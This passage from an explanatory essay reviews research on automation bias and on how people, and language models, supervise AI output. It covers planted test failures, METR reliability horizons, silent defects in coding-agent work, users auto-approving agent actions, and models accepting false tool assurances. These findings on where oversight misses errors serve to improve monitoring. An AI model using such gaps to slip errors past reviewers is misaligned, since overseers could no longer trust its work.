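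Another approach is to take the automation away for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people do three flight tasks at once for three half-hour sessions, with automation monitoring the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was bad at detecting automation failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Both groups detected significantly more failures afterward.

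Working by hand may have given people practice at recognising faults, or it may have reminded them that faults occur. The results are consistent with both explanations. The experiment continued for only another 40 minutes, so it doesn't show how often an employer would have to repeat the exercise. The manual work also took up ten minutes of an hour and a half, and during those ten minutes people could miss faults that the automation would have caught.

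In some jobs, manual work can also serve as an independent check. Suppose the clerk copies one invoice in 20 by hand, without seeing the software's version, and then compares the two. He stays in practice and learns how often the software is wrong.

Giving the task back only to people who monitor badly takes less time overall, but the employer has to know who they are. An experimenter knows about every failure because he programmed it, but at work nobody knows how many failures an operator has missed unless somebody planted them.

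### Planted failures

Airports routinely plant failures for screeners to catch. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and after the screener responds, a message reveals that it was a test. This practice, called threat image projection, makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback and lets managers measure how many threats the screeners catch.

The earlier example of a person watching a gauge, who needs stronger evidence to report a fault when faults are rare, shows how planting some could help. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases contain a real fault, and that his employer adds 42 planted ones that look just like them. Faults now make up 5% of cases instead of 1%, so he lowers his cut-off:

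| | Nothing planted | 42 faults planted |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults caught, out of 10 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| False reports | 1.2 | 6.5 |

He catches about two more real faults and makes about five more false reports. Even ignoring the time he spends on the tests, the planted faults are worth having only if a miss is at least two and a half times as bad as a false report. Missing a bomb is surely that bad, but missing a mistake on an invoice may not be. The calculation also assumes that he looks equally carefully with or without the tests. If the tests make him look more carefully, he will catch more faults without making as many false reports.

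Wolfe and colleagues tested a concentrated version of this in 2013 with 125 newly trained American airport screeners, as part of the screeners' final evaluation. The screeners searched simulated bags, first with few threats and no feedback, then with threats in half the bags and full feedback, and then with few threats again. They detected more threats in the last block than in the first, and they were more willing to report one. An employer might therefore get some of the benefit from a short burst of tests instead of planting them all day. But the screeners completed all three blocks in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

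People may learn to spot the tests. A screener may notice that the same pistol keeps appearing, or that inserted images have unnaturally sharp edges. He can then catch every test while remaining as reluctant as before to report a real threat, and his manager will see an excellent score. Like staged failures in training, planted failures include only those that somebody thought of. Somebody also has to remove the ones that people miss, so that a false figure planted among the clerk's invoices doesn't end up in the accounts.

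### The effort of looking and correcting

People may check more if the evidence is easier to see. Skitka's team gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, with no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people who make commission errors often haven't taken in the contrary evidence, and that making it easier to see would help. But the students had nothing else to do and had to read the gauge information. When Duley and colleagues put real gauges where people were already looking, people still missed failures.

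Correcting an error takes effort too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written these figures themselves. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites this experiment, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took more effort. But the extra effort also led them to reject fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68% when they had to enter the right figure and 66% when they did not, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. Beck and colleagues describe the requirement as reducing people's engagement, which seems too negative, because a worker who has to find the right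 figure may discover that the AI's suggestion was correct.

In jobs where missed errors do more harm than needless corrections, the requirement would still be a mistake. The earlier rule can take account of it. If correcting an error costs *r*, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of an error, *q* the chance of finding it, *L* the loss averted and *c* the cost of the check, as before. If each correction takes the clerk 20 minutes, he should check when more than 3.1% of entries are wrong, instead of 2.1%. And if the clerk does the correcting while somebody else bears the loss, he is better off not finding the error at all. His employer could let him flag errors with one click for a colleague to correct, at the price of the colleague's time and probably more false flags.

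Paying people for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the experiment. Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was worth 7.5 pence to a worker with an average chance of winning it, so a larger one might have done more. Many workers also could not have caught some of the errors, however hard they tried. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise.

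*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) puts more weight on motivation. It counts nine studies that found automation bias in people using AI systems that explain their outputs, and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks like their own work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies arose because participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But experts also know more about the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of skill.

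Beck and colleagues found a clearer difference between workers with different attitudes. Those sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Showing workers three wrong suggestions at the start did not help them catch later errors. Unlike a screener who fails an airport test, a worker who missed those errors apparently had no way of finding out about them.

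### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. People then have to examine the raw information themselves, and any disagreement with the system shows them which cases to check again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other designs that slow people down, such as making them wait for the advice. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

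Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

Suppose a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right, the system gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those. If the person always keeps their own answer, they get 80 right, ten fewer than if they had followed the system without looking at the cases. If they re-examine all 26 disagreements and settle them correctly, they get 98 right, but they have to judge every case themselves and 26 of them twice, so the system saves them no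 work.

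## Do the findings hold for people who supervise AI models?

People in the 1993 experiment could see a failure by looking at the gauges, because the pointer had moved. A wrong answer from an AI model can be as well written as a right one, and the evidence against it may be deep in a long document or depend on a test that nobody has written. The same model may do one kind of work nearly perfectly and another badly, and its developer may replace it within months. Recent experiments reproduce some of the older findings under these conditions, especially that people miss failures when nothing draws attention to them. But few researchers have varied how reliable an AI is and measured the share of its failures that people catch, so the central claim about reliability has had little direct testing.

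### One model, many levels of reliability

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time it takes people, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Neither figure is the length of time an agent can work unattended.

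METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* the 50% horizon, the predicted chance is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply it falls. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points fix the curve, which gives these predictions for other lengths:

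| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

A user who learns from five-minute tasks that a model is right nine times in ten, and expects the same on a task that takes a day, has an estimate of its reliability that is about twice as high as it should be.

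The exact numbers are very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. Fitting other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. Newer models are also too capable for the tests to measure well, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. But the 50% and 80% horizons remain far apart with most ways of fitting the curve, partly because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy.

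The length of a task is also only a rough guide to whether a model will fail it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems do some difficult tasks well and fail at others that seem simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture. METR found that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from particular tasks, and an operator who knew which ones could focus his checks on them.

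A person supervising an AI model would have to learn quickly, because the models are improving fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The operator in the earlier example, who checked five outputs a day, needed about 12 weeks to be fairly sure of seeing one error from a 99% reliable system, and by then a better model may have replaced it.

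A better model doesn't necessarily fail less often in use, either. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the horizon. If the horizon doubles and users respond by setting tasks twice as long, the failure rate stays the same, provided the curve keeps its steepness. Each output probably also takes longer to check. The older experiments held the task fixed, so they could not show this effect.

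### How people respond to a better or worse AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied an AI tool's error rate. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. For some participants, the failures were all on the simplest diagrams, and for others, all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn $0.50 whenever it drew the diagram they wanted.

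The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. Participants had seen the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. They had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked risk, which could explain why bids were low overall. It is harder to explain why the implied rates fell by only 12 points when the observed rates fell by 40. The older research on diagnostic aids found a similar shortfall.

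The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are surprising and make a tool seem unpredictable. Bids were slightly lower after easy failures ($0.23 against $0.25), but the difference was not significant. However, the failures followed a simple pattern that participants may have noticed. A model that fails on a mix of easy and hard work might worry them more. Participants had no chance to check the tool's output, so the experiment measured only whether they would use it.

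An earlier field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, bears more directly on whether people check an AI's work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations, and randomly varied how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and followed its recommendations more readily, which is consistent with the older experiments.

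Recruiters with the better AI also assessed applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI did. In the older research, by contrast, people usually did better overall with the better system. A better AI can make the combined result worse only if people contribute something the AI lacks, and then stop contributing it. Recruiters may well know things about applicants that an AI does not, whereas a person watching a gauge has nothing to add to software that reads the gauge correctly. One experiment isn't enough to show whether this is common.

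### What helps people find a wrong answer

Opening a source document takes time, so AI products often provide something shorter. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of shortcut with the full source. They had 162 people judge answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. An AI model wrote these errors, and the researchers edited them to match the style and detail of the right answers.

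A third of the participants could consult the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences were not significant. But people accepted 72% of answers with the article, 65% with the passages and 87% with the explanation. From these two sets of figures, one can work out roughly how people treated right and wrong answers, as the last two columns show:

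| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 98% | 40% |

People with the explanation caught about half as many errors as the others, but they also rejected hardly any right answers, so the problem was hidden in overall accuracy. Sensitivity (*d*′), calculated from these averages, is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation. The explanations seem to have made people much more willing to accept answers without making them much worse at telling right from wrong. A warning that makes people more suspicious but no more discerning has the opposite effect on their willingness to accept answers.

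If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, people with the explanation would make the right decision in 95% of cases, compared with 90% for people with the article. They would look like the better checkers, but they would miss 30 of every 50 errors, while people with the article would miss 13. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also be right 95% of the time.

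The participants had some reason to believe the explanations, because the researchers told them that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. People therefore mistook arguments in favor of the answers for independent checks. The study probably overstates the harm from a model that tries to find mistakes, but it is a fair test of products that justify whatever they have just produced.

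Irons and colleagues connect their result with the older finding that automation does more harm when it recommends a decision than when it gathers information. People who saw the passages had to judge for themselves and, if anything, rejected answers too readily. The groups differed mainly on answers that summarised several parts of an article. What people could consult made little difference for single facts, such as a location.

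The experiment shows how well people check with different materials, but not how often they would bother to check. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had not opened the material provided, and they replaced participants who repeatedly left it unopened. They also did not vary the share of wrong answers.

### Overseeing an agent

An agent may make dozens of decisions before it presents a result, and the user may see only that the result appears to work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people oversee such work in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, contained an error that the supplied tests caught on another two, and contained an error that the tests missed (a silent defect) on the remaining two. The researchers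 had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

People found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had done, and in the last three tasks they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

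They had rarely neglected to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the supplied tests. The researchers traced where each attempt stopped, which accounts for all 43 failures:

| How far people got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
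| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Running the example again or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

The five people who produced evidence of a defect without recognising it resemble the students who opened the space capsule's readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The largest group has no close counterpart in the older experiments. People in those experiments knew which gauge or reading to look at, whereas a user of a coding agent first has to work out what might be wrong. After the feedback, people recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects,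 intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The results for feedback and programming skill both suggest that urging people to check would have achieved little, because most of them were already checking.

Participants may have improved after feedback partly because they became suspicious of the experiment itself. One participant said that failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect a trap. The agent's work was also wrong on four of the six tasks, a rate that would probably make most users stop using it.

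When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed one of 11. The paper treats this as tentative evidence that vigilance fades after a single success. But people fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same set of tasks. If vigilance had only worn off, they should have gone back to fixing about 39%, not 9%. Only six people did the tasks in the order that produced the low figure, so chance is a more likely explanation. In the space-capsule experiment, by contrast, students who saw an early failure kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses.

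### Do fewer approvals mean less oversight?

Anthropic has data on what people do after hundreds of hours with its coding agent, Claude Code, which a laboratory session can't show. Users can require the agent to ask permission for each action or let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as users gained experience, they more often approved all actions automatically, but also interrupted the agent more. New users, with about ten sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

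Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and intervene when they need to. They may supervise the agent better this way if they read the important actions, because users who approve every action can do so with one click, without reading it. Some of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to approving commands without examining them.

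The interruption rate is weak evidence of this, however. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more cautious reading, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate is also measured per turn, and an agent with more freedom can do more in each turn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 20. The new user then interrupts once in every 100 actions, and the experienced user once in about 220. Interruptions per turn could therefore nearly double while interruptions per action fell by more than half.

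A count of interruptions also can't show how many mistakes users should have interrupted. Experienced users may attempt more ambitious work, which goes wrong more often, and people who found the agent frustrating may have stopped using it before they became experienced. The study of railway signallers had the same limitation.

Intervening when needed also depends on noticing the need. This strategy should work well when the agent does something visibly odd, such as editing the wrong file, but it is poorly suited to silent errors. It amounts to reliance, which worked badly in the gauge experiments when people had other work to do. Nobody has yet shown whether experienced users of agents catch a larger or smaller share of silent errors than new users. An employer could test this by planting silent errors in the agents' work.

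In the programming experiment, people spent a larger share of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect (62%) than on tasks where they did not (43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong, so how active staff are may be a poor measure of a company's oversight. People in the experiment also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, though some of that time presumably went on fixing the defect.

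### When the operator is a model

Companies increasingly use AI models to review the output of other software, which puts the model in the operator's position. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models treat a fallible tool when they look for security flaws in code. The tool was a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. It gave the models notes on operations that could be dangerous, such as reading from a list at a position that might be past its end, and on whether the code first checked that the operation was safe.

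For each flaw, the researchers had one version of the code with the flaw and one that programmers had repaired. They gave models either true or false notes about the code. In a false assurance, they told the model that the flawed version included the safety check it lacked. In a false alarm, they told the model that the repaired version lacked the check that programmers had added. The model also had the code and could have refuted either false note by reading it.

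A model called deepseek-chat identified 75% of the flawed versions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. False alarms instead improved its accuracy on the repaired versions. It correctly cleared 79% of them when given false alarms, compared with 67% when given true notes, apparently because an alarm led it to search for the check and find it. In its written answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

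Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. On average, false assurances again pulled the models' verdicts towards the false claim more than false alarms did. With false assurances, four of the seven found significantly fewer flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. A few models were hardly affected, and most of these reported flaws in nearly everything.

This resembles people's omission errors, although people tire and have other tasks, while the model only had to audit the code. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It was evidently able to refute most false assurances, but during an audit it usually did not. Refuting an assurance may be harder than refuting an alarm, because it means establishing that a check is absent rather than finding one, but that seems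 unlikely to fully explain the omissions.

The seven later models all ran with their step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering. The researchers also never varied how often the tool was right, so it is unknown whether a model checks a tool less when the tool has a good record. The question arises only if the model has access to that record. Unlike an operator who remembers years of good service, a model that starts each audit afresh has only the information in its instructions.

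Instructions to be careful did not reliably help, just as general warnings do not reliably help people. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of cases, but when the researchers repeated the test on new cases, the gain shrank to seven points and was no longer statistically significant. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help either, even where the line plainly contradicted the note.

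A separate verification step worked better. Before the audit, the researchers had the model check every note, then showed it which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved only from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. The step doubles the number of requests to the model, so the earlier rule about whether a check is worthwhile still applies, though a model's time is usually much cheaper than an operator's.
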